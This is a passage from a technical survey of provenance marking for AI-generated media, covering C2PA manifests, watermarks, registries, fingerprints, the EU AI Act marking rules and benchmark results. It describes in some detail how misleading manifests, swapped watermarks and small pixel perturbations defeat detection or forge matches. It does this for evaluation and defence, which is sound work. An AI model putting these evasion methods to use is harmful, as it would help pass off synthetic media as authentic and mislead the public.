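None of these tools reads every company's watermark along with the manifest. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may need two tools, plus others for other companies' watermarks, and has to combine the results themselves. Meta, for example, has a separate checker for its Muse Image models. Constantin cites a July 2026 Reuters finding that this checker missed Meta's own pictures after they were cropped.

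Google is more cautious in its FAQ for the detector, as Rijo summarizes it, than on its Gemini help page. It acknowledges that a clean result doesn't rule out AI, that heavy compression reduces accuracy, and that the detector can in very rare cases flag unmarked media. The FAQ doesn't give error rates. The SynthID-O results in Google's research paper can't substitute for them, because they come from laboratory tests, not from the mixture of marks and uploads that the website handles.

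### The European marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this requirement from August 2, 2026.

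The layered approach comes from the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the article. The article itself doesn't prescribe a technique or require two layers. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked signatories to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. OpenAI and several other major AI providers have signed the code.

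The layered approach is more limited for text. A passage copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a manifest, so only the watermark can identify it. In October 2026 OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU with a method called textGrain, which slightly adjusts the random choices between possible next words. OpenAI tested the method in the EU's 24 official languages, with 1% of unmarked texts falsely flagged. At the standard setting, it detected 69% of marked texts in Spanish but only 42% in Romanian. According to OpenAI, the code exempts outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, because short passages rarely contain enough choices to carry a detectable mark.

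For images, a company can meet a requirement for two layers without connecting them. The file then has a valid manifest and a readable watermark, but nothing ensures that they agree.

### When the layers contradict each other

Nemecek and colleagues studied pictures whose valid manifest describes human editing while their watermark identifies them as AI-generated, a conflict they call an "Integrity Clash". Creating one requires no stolen key or broken cryptography. The manifest omits the picture's AI origin, as the C2PA specification permits, and the watermark extractor uses only the pixels. Both checks succeed, but a person who sees only the manifest is misled about the picture's origin.

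The researchers generated 500 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels with Stable Diffusion XL, using varied prompts. They turned off the generator's built-in watermark and added Pixel Seal's 256-bit mark. They then made two sets of the images, both with valid manifests. One set's manifests disclosed the AI origin, while the other's described an edited picture and didn't mention AI.

They also uploaded one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that displays manifests. Without a manifest, the site reported no Content Credential. With the honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated and named the model. With the misleading manifest, it presented the same picture as human-edited and didn't mention AI. In both signed cases, the only warning was that the site didn't recognize the certificate's issuer. A certificate from a recognized authority would have removed that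 warning.

The proposed remedy is a joint check. The software validates the manifest, looks in it for a disclosure of AI generation, and reads the watermark, counting it as present if bit accuracy exceeds 0.75. If the manifest is valid, the watermark is present and the disclosure is missing, the software reports a contradiction. The team also tested whether the contradiction would survive ordinary processing before signing:

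| Processing of the marked image | Lowest bit accuracy among 500 images | Wrong bits out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.973 | 7 |
| JPEG at quality 80 | 0.973 | 7 |
| 10% center crop, then resizing | 0.902 | 25 |
| Simulated screenshot | 0.906 | 24 |

JPEG compression reduced average bit accuracy only from 0.999 to 0.998, and even the worst image scored well above the threshold. The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 2,000 whose watermark and manifest contradicted each other.

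The perfect score mostly confirms that Pixel Seal survives mild editing, which its developers had already shown under harsher conditions. The 3,500 images are seven versions of the same 500 pictures: unmarked, marked without a manifest, marked with each type of manifest, and three processed versions with the misleading manifest. The researchers wrote both manifest templates themselves, so looking up the disclosure was easy. Once the manifest has been read, the right answer follows from whether the watermark passes the threshold.

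There is less evidence on false alarms. For unmarked images, the paper reports an average bit accuracy of 0.502 and a lowest value of 0.410. It treats the lowest value as reassurance against false detections, but the highest would have been the relevant one. The check classified all 500 unmarked images correctly, so none reached the threshold, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. The coin-flip calculation for a 256-bit mark suggests a far lower rate, if its assumptions hold.

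More importantly, the unmarked images were all AI-generated and had no manifests, so the study never tested the state it calls Authenticated Content, in which a picture has a valid manifest and no watermark. A signed photograph from a camera is in this state, and a news agency would want to know how often the joint check wrongly flags one. The manifest shouldn't affect the extractor, so there's no particular reason to expect a problem, but real photographs would have made a better test than more Stable Diffusion images.

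The study also used a single, unusually robust watermark, certificates that the team issued to itself, and no video or audio. Nemecek and colleagues recognize that editing could push a weaker watermark below the detection threshold. The misleading manifest would then be the only signal left, and the joint check would place the picture in the same category as an honest signed photograph. They consider this more dangerous than the contradiction between watermark and manifest. They also suggest that an attacker who removes the watermark leaves a noticeable gap. That is doubtful for anything presented as a photograph, because ordinary photographs don't have an AI watermark.

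The published rule can also fail on partial AI edits, because it accepts only one value, "trained algorithmic media", as disclosure. Suppose a photographer extends the edge of a real picture with AI, and the manifest accurately describes this as a partial AI edit, using a different value. The watermark would be present but the expected value would be missing, so the rule would report a contradiction where there is none. A practical version would have to accept several kinds of disclosure and flag a mismatch for a person to investigate, not treat it as proof of a fake.

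### Cross-checking in current tools

In early 2026 Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared a file's watermark with its signed manifest, and the C2PA specification didn't require software to look for a watermark before signing. OpenAI's checker, which appeared a few months later, reads both layers but leaves the comparison to the user. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to read the C2PA and SynthID results independently, and the checker's response contains no overall verdict.

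Given a contradictory picture from an OpenAI model, this checker would return "detected" for SynthID. It would return "not detected" for C2PA, because OpenAI counts only manifests that it issued itself and that record AI generation. A picture that had lost its manifest would produce the same results. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to check another field, which shows whether the file has a valid manifest from someone else. The response still wouldn't show how that manifest describes the picture, so the developer would need separate C2PA software to find out whether the manifest discloses the use of AI.

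OpenAI's checker would still be more useful than Content Credentials Verify was in the experiment, since the positive watermark result would show that AI was involved. The contradiction is most harmful on sites and apps that display only the manifest. Google's Gemini app also reads both layers, but its help page explains the two results under separate headings and gives no guidance on what to do if they conflict.

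Nemecek and colleagues argue that cross-checking is technically simple because the manifest validator and the watermark detector already exist. Comparing their results is simple, but getting access to the detectors is harder. The researchers had Pixel Seal's extractor on their own computers, but a social network that wanted to screen uploads for contradictions would need an arrangement with every company whose watermark it hoped to read, since Google's public website bans bulk checks and OpenAI's service finds only OpenAI's marks. Google is better placed because it operates the SynthID detector and already validates manifests in several products.

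The researchers also suggest changing the C2PA specification so that editing software must check for existing watermarks before it signs. This would catch unintentional omissions, such as when an editing program records its own changes but not the picture's origin. It would do less against a determined signer, who could use software that skips the check. The change would also put watermark detectors in or within easy reach of every compliant editing program, where attackers could query them far more freely than current limits allow.

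## A watermark that points to a signed record

In the pointer design, each picture's watermark carries its own code, rather than the company-wide code used in most side-by-side systems. A registry maps that code to the picture's signed manifest. C2PA calls a watermark used this way a soft binding. The term also covers fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that software computes from a picture without changing it.

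### From the picture to the record and back

Suppose the operator of the generator in the railway example adopts this design. Its software picks an identifier, such as a long random number, and embeds it in the picture. It then writes the manifest, which contains the usual hash of the marked file and a soft-binding assertion with the identifier and the name of the watermarking method. The operator signs the manifest, attaches it to the file and stores a copy in the registry, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.

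The third person in the example has only the screenshot. Their software runs its watermark extractors until one finds a mark, then sends the identifier to a registry. C2PA has standardized this request in its Soft Binding Resolution API, a web interface. The software submits the identifier and the name of the watermarking method, and the API returns the names of matching manifests, up to ten by default. A second request fetches the manifest itself. The software then checks the signature and certificate as it would for a manifest embedded in the file.

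Adobe runs such a service for its TrustMark watermark. Adobe's developer guide, *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, describes a workflow in which the software decodes the identifier, uploads the picture with the identifier as a hint, and receives the name and address of the manifest. Developers need an access key from Adobe.

The design can also work within one company. C2PA gives the example of a media company whose older editing software strips manifests. The company watermarks each incoming file and keeps the manifest in an internal registry. At the end of production, it reads the watermark, fetches the manifest and lists it as an ingredient in a new one. The company controls both the watermarking and the lookup, so it avoids most of the problems of a public registry.

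### What the recovered record proves

A valid signature shows that the operator signed the recovered manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the manifest belongs to the screenshot. The hard binding contains the hash of the original file, so the hash check fails on the screenshot, which is a different file. The link between the screenshot and the manifest therefore depends on the watermark and the registry's mapping.

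The software can rely less on the mapping by comparing the identifier it read with the one in the signed soft-binding assertion. If the registry returned the wrong manifest, the two would differ. Checking the identifier does not show that the operator watermarked this particular picture, because an identifier copied into another picture leads to the same genuine record.

For this reason, C2PA specifies that a soft binding "shall not be used as a hard binding". A soft binding has to match altered copies to be useful. If someone painted a stranded train into the railway picture, the watermark would probably survive and still lead to the manifest. Treating that match as a hard binding would certify the altered picture as unchanged.

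The weaker link is often enough for labelling synthetic media. C2PA describes a designer who generates a picture of a monument destroyed by a flood, and a second person who posts a screenshot of it as news. A browser reads the watermark, fetches the manifest and shows that the picture was made by AI. That label remains useful even if someone has cropped or retouched the screenshot. But a small retouch to a news photograph could by itself deceive people, and the recovered manifest wouldn't reveal it.

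A recovered manifest can also expose a false one. If an attacker replaces the manifest in a file but leaves the watermark, the software can compare the new manifest with the one in the registry. An attacker can defeat this comparison by also replacing the watermark and registering a false record under it. According to C2PA, the viewer's remaining protection is then to notice that the attacker signed the record, not the original creator. This is difficult for a viewer who has never heard of either of them.

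### How many records an identifier can address

An identifier of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. A single registry can issue them in sequence and use every one. Independent registries would have to coordinate to do that, so choosing identifiers at random is simpler, but duplicates then appear long before the values run out. The chance of at least one duplicate reaches 50% after about

$$m \approx \sqrt{2\ln 2 \cdot 2^n} \approx 1.18 \times 2^{n/2}$$

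random choices.

| Identifier length | Possible values | Random choices for a 50% chance of a duplicate | Chance that a random value matches one of a billion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 300 | Too few values for a billion records |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 77,000 | 23% |
| 61 bits | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Sixteen bits might be enough for a small archive. Google was marking over half a billion images and videos a day in 2026, and at that rate would use up all 32-bit values in little more than a week. The supply of 128-bit values is effectively unlimited. C2PA names each manifest with a UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier. InvisMark's 256-bit payload can hold the UUID directly, leaving 128 bits for error correction.

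TrustMark falls in between. Collomosse and Parsons use 28 of its 100 bits to correct up to four errors, which leaves 72 bits, or about 5 × 10²¹ values. The 61-bit row in the table is for a setting that corrects five errors.

### Dependence on the registry

The identifier is useful only with the registry. If the registry is offline or its owner has closed it, a verifier can still read the watermark but can't use it to find the signed manifest, even if the manifest still exists on someone's disk.

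Software also has to find the right registry. As of November 2026, only six of the first 44 entries in C2PA's list of approved soft-binding methods give the address of a lookup service. Those six come from three companies, and one is a demonstration whose test certificates no trust authority recognizes. TrustMark's entries give no address, although Adobe runs a service for it. A browser that recognizes a watermark may therefore need a built-in address to look it up.

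Collomosse and Parsons consider a single registry for all the world's images impractical. They propose a distributed ledger, a database that several parties maintain jointly without having to trust one another, to map each watermark identifier to a manifest and the address of its registry. C2PA describes a directory service with a similar function. Either would give the browser the registry's address, but the lookup would still fail if that registry did not respond.

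A registry can't forge a manifest without the signer's private key, but it can withhold one. Each lookup also reveals to the registry that someone at a particular internet address has a particular picture. C2PA's interface lets software send either the identifier alone or the whole picture. Sending only the identifier is more private, especially for a picture that isn't already public.

Records can also disappear. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends that registries let creators redact or remove their records for privacy. A photographer in danger may need that option. But a viewer who gets no result can't tell whether the creator withdrew the record, the registry lost it or the extractor misread the picture. C2PA also warns in *Due Diligence Actions* that a soft binding may lead back to an earlier manifest containing information that the creator has since redacted.

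### Fingerprints as a second way to find a record

Collomosse and Parsons, both at Adobe, propose combining signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is computed from a picture's visible content, so nobody can strip it from the picture. An archive can also fingerprint photographs it published before watermarking existed.

With fingerprints alone, however, a web browser would have to look up every picture on a page that lacked a manifest to find out whether a record existed. This would burden the registry and expose much of what the user was reading. In the three-part design, the browser looks up only those in which it detects a watermark, using the exact key that the watermark supplies. It then compares the picture with a fingerprint stored in the recovered manifest to check that the watermark has not come from another picture.

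Adobe trained its fingerprinting network to give similar fingerprints to resized or recompressed copies of a picture and different fingerprints to copies with editorial changes. Its software shortlists pictures with similar fingerprints, and a second network compares the picture being checked with each candidate. Collomosse and Parsons call this second stage essential for excluding false matches at scale. In 2024, Adobe was fingerprinting many millions of generated images a day.

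### The October 2026 benchmark

Earlier benchmarks tested either watermarks or fingerprints, but Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested both, separately and together, in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. All three work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops content-provenance software. They state that the company developed none of the tested methods and has no commercial relationship with their developers. They also disclose that Claude drafted the paper and wrote the analysis code, which they published along with the results.

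The watermark tests covered 12 methods in 39 configurations: 25 for images, 7 for audio and 7 for video. The researchers marked 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips of 2.5 seconds each, and applied 32 kinds of routine processing, such as compression, resizing and cropping. To qualify, a configuration needed licenses that permit commercial use, adequate evidence on false positives, and a bit accuracy of at least 95% after one common form of compression, both on average and on the worst group of test media. Of the 25 image configurations, 18 qualified.

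The fingerprint tests covered 35 methods and 79 transformations, many of them harsher, including rotation, meme captions and loud background music. The image registry held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, the audio registry 6,350 recordings, and the video registry 443 clips.

Pixel Seal had the best balance of invisibility, robustness and speed for images at a strength of 0.15, below its default of 0.2. After JPEG compression at quality 75, it kept 98.8% of its bits, but all 256 were correct in only 32% of images, or 77% at the default strength. A registry that used Pixel Seal's raw payload as a lookup key would therefore miss many images even when nearly all the watermark bits were correct. TrustMark, the only tested method with built-in error correction, returned the exact identifier for every image at its default strength.

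TrustMark was much weaker against cropping. Its bit accuracy fell to 60% when the crop kept 70% of each side, and to chance when it kept 50%. Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 83% at that smaller crop. Adding error correction to Pixel Seal looks like the obvious next step, but the benchmark didn't include that combination.

Chunky Seal's bit accuracy after the same JPEG compression averaged 93.4%, but only 78.9% on the Kodak set of small photographs. Even an ideal error-correcting code would need 89% to recover an Ed25519 signature from the watermark's 1,024 bits.

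For audio, AudioSeal's standard version performed best, with all 16 bits correct in 98% of cases after MP3 compression. A streaming version did as well on MP3, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers converted the audio to telephone bandwidth and back. For video, Pixel Seal and Video Seal each failed on one clip at their default strength and passed on all six at twice that strength. Increasing the strength further didn't help, since Video Seal degraded the picture more and read fewer bits correctly at 1.1 than at 0.4.

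#### False identifiers

The researchers compared two decision rules. A blind rule relies on the detector's own result. An expected-payload test compares the extracted bits with a payload the verifier already has and accepts the watermark if enough bits match.

TrustMark produced many false positives under the blind rule. The team tested its four variants on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions: untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped. Depending on the variant, the detector reported a valid identifier in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, and in 2.1% to 4.4% of all readings.

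Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute this to error correction. The decoder accepts any string of bits that is close enough to a valid codeword, and random strings sometimes are. In the tested setting, TrustMark adds 35 bits of redundancy to a 61-bit identifier and can correct five errors. For fair, independent bits, the chance of a false codeword is then

$$\frac{1}{2^{35}}\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{96}{i} \approx 0.0019,$$

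or about 0.2%. The measured rates are more than ten times higher, so this can't be the whole explanation. The bits from unmarked pictures may not be independent, or the decoder may also accept codewords from TrustMark's weaker error-correction settings.

The expected-payload test removed the false detections. It required at least 74 of TrustMark's 100 transmitted bits to match, which fair coin flips would achieve less than once in a million attempts. No unmarked image reached the threshold, and the closest comparison had 71 matching bits. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that bits decoded from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips. Without that assumption, finding no false matches in 85 images establishes only that the false-match rate is below about 4%.

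The test also requires an expected payload, which a person with a stripped picture doesn't have. If the software uses the decoded identifier to fetch a manifest, the identifier in that manifest will necessarily match. The test is useful when the candidate record comes from somewhere else, such as a fingerprint match or a manifest still attached to the file. Otherwise, protection against false matches depends on how few of the possible identifiers are in use. If a registry holds a billion records with 61-bit identifiers, a random false identifier has about a 4 in 10 billion chance of matching one. With 32 bits, nearly a quarter of false identifiers would lead to someone else's record.

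A registry can also tolerate errors by comparing the extracted bits with every stored payload and accepting a close match, but each record adds another chance of a false match. For a 256-bit payload, the researchers required 167 matching bits, which is enough when checking against a single expected payload but not when searching ten million. Under the coin-flip assumption, requiring 187 would keep the chance of any false match in the whole search below one in a million. After compression, Pixel Seal normally still recovers well over 187 bits correctly.

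AudioSeal's 16 bits are too few for either approach, so a verifier has to rely on AudioSeal's separate detection score. That score produced no false detections on the 46 unmarked clips, but showing that the false detection rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,688 unmarked clips without an error.

#### False matches in large registries

Fingerprint searches have the same problem, but no coin-flip formula gives the chance $p$ that two unrelated pictures match, so researchers have to measure it. In a registry of $N$ records, an unregistered picture has $Np$ false matches on average. The benchmark's main setting allowed one false match per ten million comparisons, or about one per hundred searches of its image registry. A registry of ten million pictures would need a rate of one in a billion to keep false matches that rare, and the test set was too small to measure rates that low.

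At the main setting, the best fingerprint found the right record for 75.5% of the altered pictures, but its developer had trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial research. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network from Meta, did best among the methods open to commercial use, at 65.0%. PDQ, a simpler fingerprint that technology companies use to share lists of known images, found the right record for 49.5%, and the 64-bit version of ISCC did so for 42.7%. ISCC is an ISO standard and the only open fingerprint on C2PA's list that covers several types of media.

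Near-copies affected the results more than the choice of method did. The researchers removed most of them, such as the same artwork sold on cases for different phones, before their main tests. When they left them in as separate records, no method found more than 24% of altered pictures at a threshold meant to give false matches in 1% of searches. A news archive with many frames from the same photo burst might have a similar problem.

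An additional check that compared small visual details and their positions didn't help, because near-copies match in those respects too. With DINOv2, detection was 60.9% with the check and 61.2% without it, at comparable false-match limits. This seems to conflict with Adobe's experience, but the benchmark used a generic method for the check rather than Adobe's trained network, which has no public code.

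#### Using watermarks and fingerprints together

For the combined test, the researchers watermarked registered media, altered the marked copies and tried to identify them by both routes:

| Media and methods | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Images: TrustMark and ISCC | 62% | 47% | 66% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
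| Video: Video Seal and ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% |

At least one of the two image methods succeeded on 69% of copies. The figure would have been 85% if they had failed independently, but they often failed on the same copies. The watermark did better with noise, added text and simulated rephotography, while the fingerprint did better with padding, meme layouts and slight rotation. Neither worked on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or screenshots.

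The screenshots in this test showed the picture inside a template of a larger screen, which is harder to handle than the resized and recompressed copy that Nemecek and colleagues used. In the railway example, the third person might need to crop away the app's buttons and captions before either method would work. Pixel Seal might have done better than TrustMark on some of these images, given its results on crops, but the researchers didn't include it in the combined test.

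The audio and video results aren't directly comparable. AudioSeal had to return its exact code, and it failed on many excerpts, noisy recordings and changes of speed that weren't in the milder watermark test. Its codes were also so short that two of 200 recordings with randomly chosen codes received the same one. Video Seal only had to match the payload the researchers expected. Its 92% result therefore shows that the watermark survived, not that a registry could have identified every clip from it.

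These results concern ordinary editing. An attacker who knew the fingerprinting method could evade DINOv2 on every test image by changing each pixel by at most two brightness steps out of 256. PDQ was somewhat harder to evade, with 22% of images succeeding at two steps and 97% at eight. The best image fingerprint was also the most vulnerable to forged matches. With changes of up to four steps, an attacker could make 87% of unrelated pictures match a registered picture of their choice.

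#### Fingerprints and processors

Embedding a watermark can change a picture's fingerprint. After the researchers added TrustMark, 62.0% of images no longer matched their originals under ISCC, compared with 5.7% for DINOv2 and 0.3% for PDQ. They think this happens because ISCC trims plain borders before it computes the fingerprint, and a faint watermark on a white background can change where the trimming stops. Product photographs often have white backgrounds, so the ISCC figure would probably be lower for ordinary scenes.

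The remedy is to embed the watermark before computing the fingerprint. Searches of the registry found 47% of the altered copies when it held ISCC codes of the marked versions, and 19% when it held codes of the unmarked originals.

Anyone who can read a manifest can read the fingerprint inside it, and that fingerprint can reveal some of the image's content. The researchers trained a network to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails of 64 by 64 pixels, and the thumbnails made from DINOv2 fingerprints showed recognizable colors, layouts and types of object. The researchers advise services to keep raw fingerprints on their own servers and publish only versions scrambled with a secret key.

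The type of processor can also affect the decoded bits. The team decoded 12 marked video files and one marked image on a server with an AMD processor and on an Apple computer. In two of the video files, the computers disagreed on one or two of the 256 bits. The difference arose when each machine converted the video's color format to red, green and blue. When both machines received the same pixel values, the watermark network gave almost identical outputs. Without error correction, one wrong bit makes an exact lookup fail, although it makes no difference to an expected-payload test. The researchers recommend using the same color-conversion code on every machine.

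## Writing a whole signature into the media

The pointer design stops working when the registry is offline or closed. An operator can avoid this by writing the signature and the statement it covers into the picture or sound itself. In the railway example, the operator would sign a short statement such as "AI-generated" and hide the statement and its signature in the pixels. The third person could then check the screenshot offline, without disclosing to a registry which picture they were viewing. The check would still work years after the operator had gone out of business. Bistroń and Piotrowski expect that a watermark with enough room could hold a complete description of a picture, including its author, license and editing history.

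The third person still needs the operator's public key and a reason to trust it. A certificate would help with both, but certificates are usually much longer than a signature, so these systems generally assume that the person already has the key. Someone would have to maintain a list of trusted keys and install it on that person's device beforehand.

### Every bit has to be right

A 512-bit Ed25519 signature fits easily in a picture that never has to survive editing. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a version of the scheme that Cox and colleagues sketched, with the signature hidden in the lowest bit of each color value. This changes each color value by at most one step out of 256, which keeps the PSNR at 48 decibels or higher. A 512 by 512 pixel color image has 786,432 of these bits, enough for 1,536 signatures, but ordinary JPEG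 compression scrambles them.

A robust watermark can hold far fewer bits, and some of them are usually decoded incorrectly. If each bit is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all 512 bits of a signature are right with probability $p^{512}$. At a bit accuracy of 0.99, only about six signatures in a thousand would verify. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that writing signatures bit by bit is too fragile.

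However, the calculation leaves out error correction. A Reed–Solomon code adds extra bytes calculated from the data, and every two extra bytes let the decoder repair one wrong byte, wherever it is. The audio system described below adds 30 bytes to 115 bytes of data, so it can repair up to 15 wrong bytes out of 145. A byte is wrong if any of its eight bits is wrong, which happens with probability $q = 1 - p^8$. The chance of recovering everything is therefore

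$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{15}\binom{145}{i}q^i(1-q)^{145-i}.$$

| Bit accuracy | 512-bit signature without error correction | 145 bytes with Reed–Solomon code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 0.995 | 8% | 99.98% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.98 | 0.003% | 7% |

At 99% bit accuracy, an average of 11 bytes are wrong, and the code can usually repair them. At 98%, the average is nearly 22, which is usually too many to repair, and the signature is then useless. Detection still works with far more errors than this.

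Real errors aren't independent, which can help or hurt. A byte with eight wrong bits is no harder to repair than a byte with one, so errors that fall close together do less damage than the independent errors assumed in the table. Errors can also be concentrated in a few difficult files. If 90 of 100 recordings come through perfectly and the other 10 have 80% bit accuracy, the average is 98%, but 90% of the signatures verify instead of the 7% expected with independent errors. Average bit accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well these systems work, and the share of files whose signature verifies is a better one.

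### How Asymmetric Phase Coding signs a recording

Yang and colleagues designed Asymmetric Phase Coding (APC) to carry a complete Ed25519 signature in audio without any trained networks. The signer signs a message of up to 159 bytes. The software then joins a two-byte length field, the message and the 64-byte signature, and adds 30 bytes of Reed–Solomon redundancy. With the 49-byte message used in the tests, the total is 145 bytes, or 1,160 bits. Forty-nine bytes can hold a name, a date and perhaps a short identifier, but not a full manifest.

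Next, the software cuts the recording into frames of 2,048 samples, each about 46 milliseconds long, and splits every frame into its component frequencies. Each frequency has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in its cycle). APC processes the frames in groups of eight and writes the payload into both the phases and the magnitudes. A hash of the signer's public key determines which frequencies carry which bits, so anyone with the public key can locate every bit, and the private key is the only secret in the system.

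The phase channel uses 240 frequencies between about 1.3 and 6.5 kilohertz. The software writes a 1 by setting a frequency's phase to $+\pi/2$ and a 0 by setting it to $-\pi/2$. It changes only the first frame in each group of eight. An earlier version changed all eight frames, but the decoder read only one, so the other seven changes made the recording sound worse for no benefit.

Lossy compression disturbs phases but leaves magnitudes roughly intact, which is why APC also has a magnitude channel. It works on pairs of neighboring frequencies between about 2.2 and 7.3 kilohertz. For each pair, the software averages the logarithm of each magnitude over the eight frames of a group, giving $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and calculates

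$$d = \ell_1 - \ell_2, \qquad c = \mathrm{round}(d/\Delta),$$

where the step $\Delta$ is normally 1. An even $c$ stands for 0 and an odd $c$ for 1. The software then moves $d$ to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$ that stands for the right bit:

$$c' = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } c \text{ already stands for the right bit,}\\ c+1 & \text{if not, and } d \ge c\Delta,\\ c-1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad d_{\text{new}} = c'\Delta.$$

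Engineers call this method quantization index modulation. Suppose $d$ is 2.3, so $c$ is 2, which stands for 0. The software can write a 0 by moving $d$ to 2.0, or a 1 by moving it to 3.0. To reach 3.0, it raises $\ell_1$ by 0.35 and lowers $\ell_2$ by the same amount, which makes one frequency about 42% stronger and its neighbor about 30% weaker. A decoder reading this pair alone will then get the bit wrong only if compression shifts $d$ by more than 0.5.

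In a ten-second clip, APC writes one copy of the payload into the phases of the first 2.2 seconds and two copies into the magnitudes of the first 7.8 seconds. It never writes more than one copy into the phases, however long the recording. The decoder adds up the evidence from the two magnitude copies before deciding on each bit, so a clear reading in one can outweigh a doubtful reading in the other.

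The verifier works out the layout from the public key, reads both channels, repairs errors and checks the signature. It accepts the recording if either channel yields a valid signature, and it doesn't need the unmarked original. Each channel begins with a header that gives the payload's length. The Reed–Solomon code doesn't protect this header, so if it is damaged, the verifier tries all 160 possible message lengths. This is safe because a wrong guess would still have to yield a valid signature to be accepted. When Yang and colleagues silenced the first 5% of each clip, 99.2% of signatures still verified with this fallback, while a version that relied on the header verified none.

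The magnitude channel needs at least 4.09 seconds of sound to hold the 49-byte message. APC does not sign anything shorter, which rules out many sound effects and very short voice clips.

### The 1,905-clip benchmark

Yang and colleagues signed 1,905 ten-second clips of people reading audiobooks, saved them as ordinary 16-bit audio and tested them under eight conditions. The signatures verified in 1,902 clips (99.8%) with no further processing, and in 1,900 after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. OGG Vorbis compression at the same bitrate gave the worst result, with 1,873 clips (98.3%).

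In each of the other five conditions, exactly 1,902 clips verified, but these tests were easy for the payload to survive, unlike MP3 and OGG compression. FLAC compression is lossless. The two cropping tests silenced the last 10% or 20% of a clip, after the end of the payload. The remaining two tests, a low-pass filter and a conversion to a lower sampling rate and back, mostly removed frequencies above 8 kilohertz, where APC writes nothing.

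The verifier accepted none of 30,480 attempts with the wrong public key and none of 3,810 with unsigned recordings. The wrong-key result was predictable because a different key gives a different layout, and none of those attempts got past error correction. Unsigned recordings were a slightly better test because they produced 3,866 candidates that reached the signature check, which rejected them all.

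The method also works reasonably well on other material. Of 2,048 clips of music, meetings, phone calls and other sounds, 97.1% to 99.4% verified, depending on the condition. The weakest set was 72 simulated emergency calls in telephone quality, of which only 72% verified after OGG compression. Telephone audio has little energy in the frequencies that APC normally uses. When the researchers moved the magnitude channel to lower frequencies, all 72 calls verified in every condition.

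They also tested 1,000 of the speech clips at different bitrates:

| Codec | 96 kbps | 128 kbps | 192 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 98.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Opus | 96.3% | 98.9% | Not tested |
| AAC | Not reported | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| OGG Vorbis | Not reported | 97.8% | 99.7% |

These bitrates suit podcasts and music, but voice messages and internet calls often use much lower ones. The paper lists MP3 down to 32 kbps and Opus down to 12 kbps as measured conditions, but the codec results it reports start at 96 kbps. The only exception I can find is a test in which an earlier version of APC verified on all 30 clips after MP3 compression at 64 kbps. It is therefore unclear how well APC works on a typical voice message. This gap is important because cloned voices in phone scams are one reason to want signed audio.

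Some cleaning tools also damage the signature. Of 300 signed clips, 83% verified after the noise remover DNS64 and 62% after DeepFilterNet3. An optional search can realign APC if someone adds or removes a short stretch of sound, but Yang and colleagues don't expect it to reliably survive changes of speed or pitch, or playback through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

### The cost in sound quality

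APC's signed clips averaged a PESQ score of 3.82. PESQ is a standard computed estimate of how good speech sounds compared with the original, with a maximum of about 4.6. AudioSeal scored 4.45 on the same clips, so its 16-bit mark is clearly less intrusive.

Much of this gap comes from the larger payload. In a separate test on 30 clips, Yang and colleagues cut APC's payload to 16 bits:

| Watermark | Payload | PESQ | Signal-to-noise ratio |
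|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 4.49 | 27.3 dB |
| APC, reduced | 16 bits | 4.20 | 26.4 dB |
| APC, signed | 1,160 bits | 3.52 | 15.6 dB |

The signed version scored 0.97 points below AudioSeal, and reducing the payload removed about 0.68 of that difference. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the team measured AudioSeal against a downsampled copy of the original. This test also used the earlier version of APC that changed more frames than necessary, so its signed clips scored lower than in the main benchmark.

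A signer can improve the sound by reducing the step $\Delta$, which makes smaller changes to the magnitudes but leaves less room for error. Halving it raised PESQ on the main benchmark from 3.82 to 4.11 but lowered the verification rate after OGG compression from 98.3% to 95.1%. The MP3 result barely changed, so the smaller step seems a good choice for a broadcaster that distributes only MP3 files. A signer using APC can also add AudioSeal's learned watermark to the same recording.

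On one processor core, the Python version verifies a signed clip in about 3 milliseconds and takes about 320 milliseconds to reject an unmarked one, because it tries every message length. That is fast enough for a listener checking whether a particular broadcaster signed a clip. A listener who doesn't know who might have signed it has to try each public key separately, because the layout depends on the key. With a thousand trusted keys, rejecting an unsigned clip would take over five minutes, or about 22 seconds with the faster Rust version. A short learned watermark that identified the likely signer would avoid most of these checks.

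### Signed video

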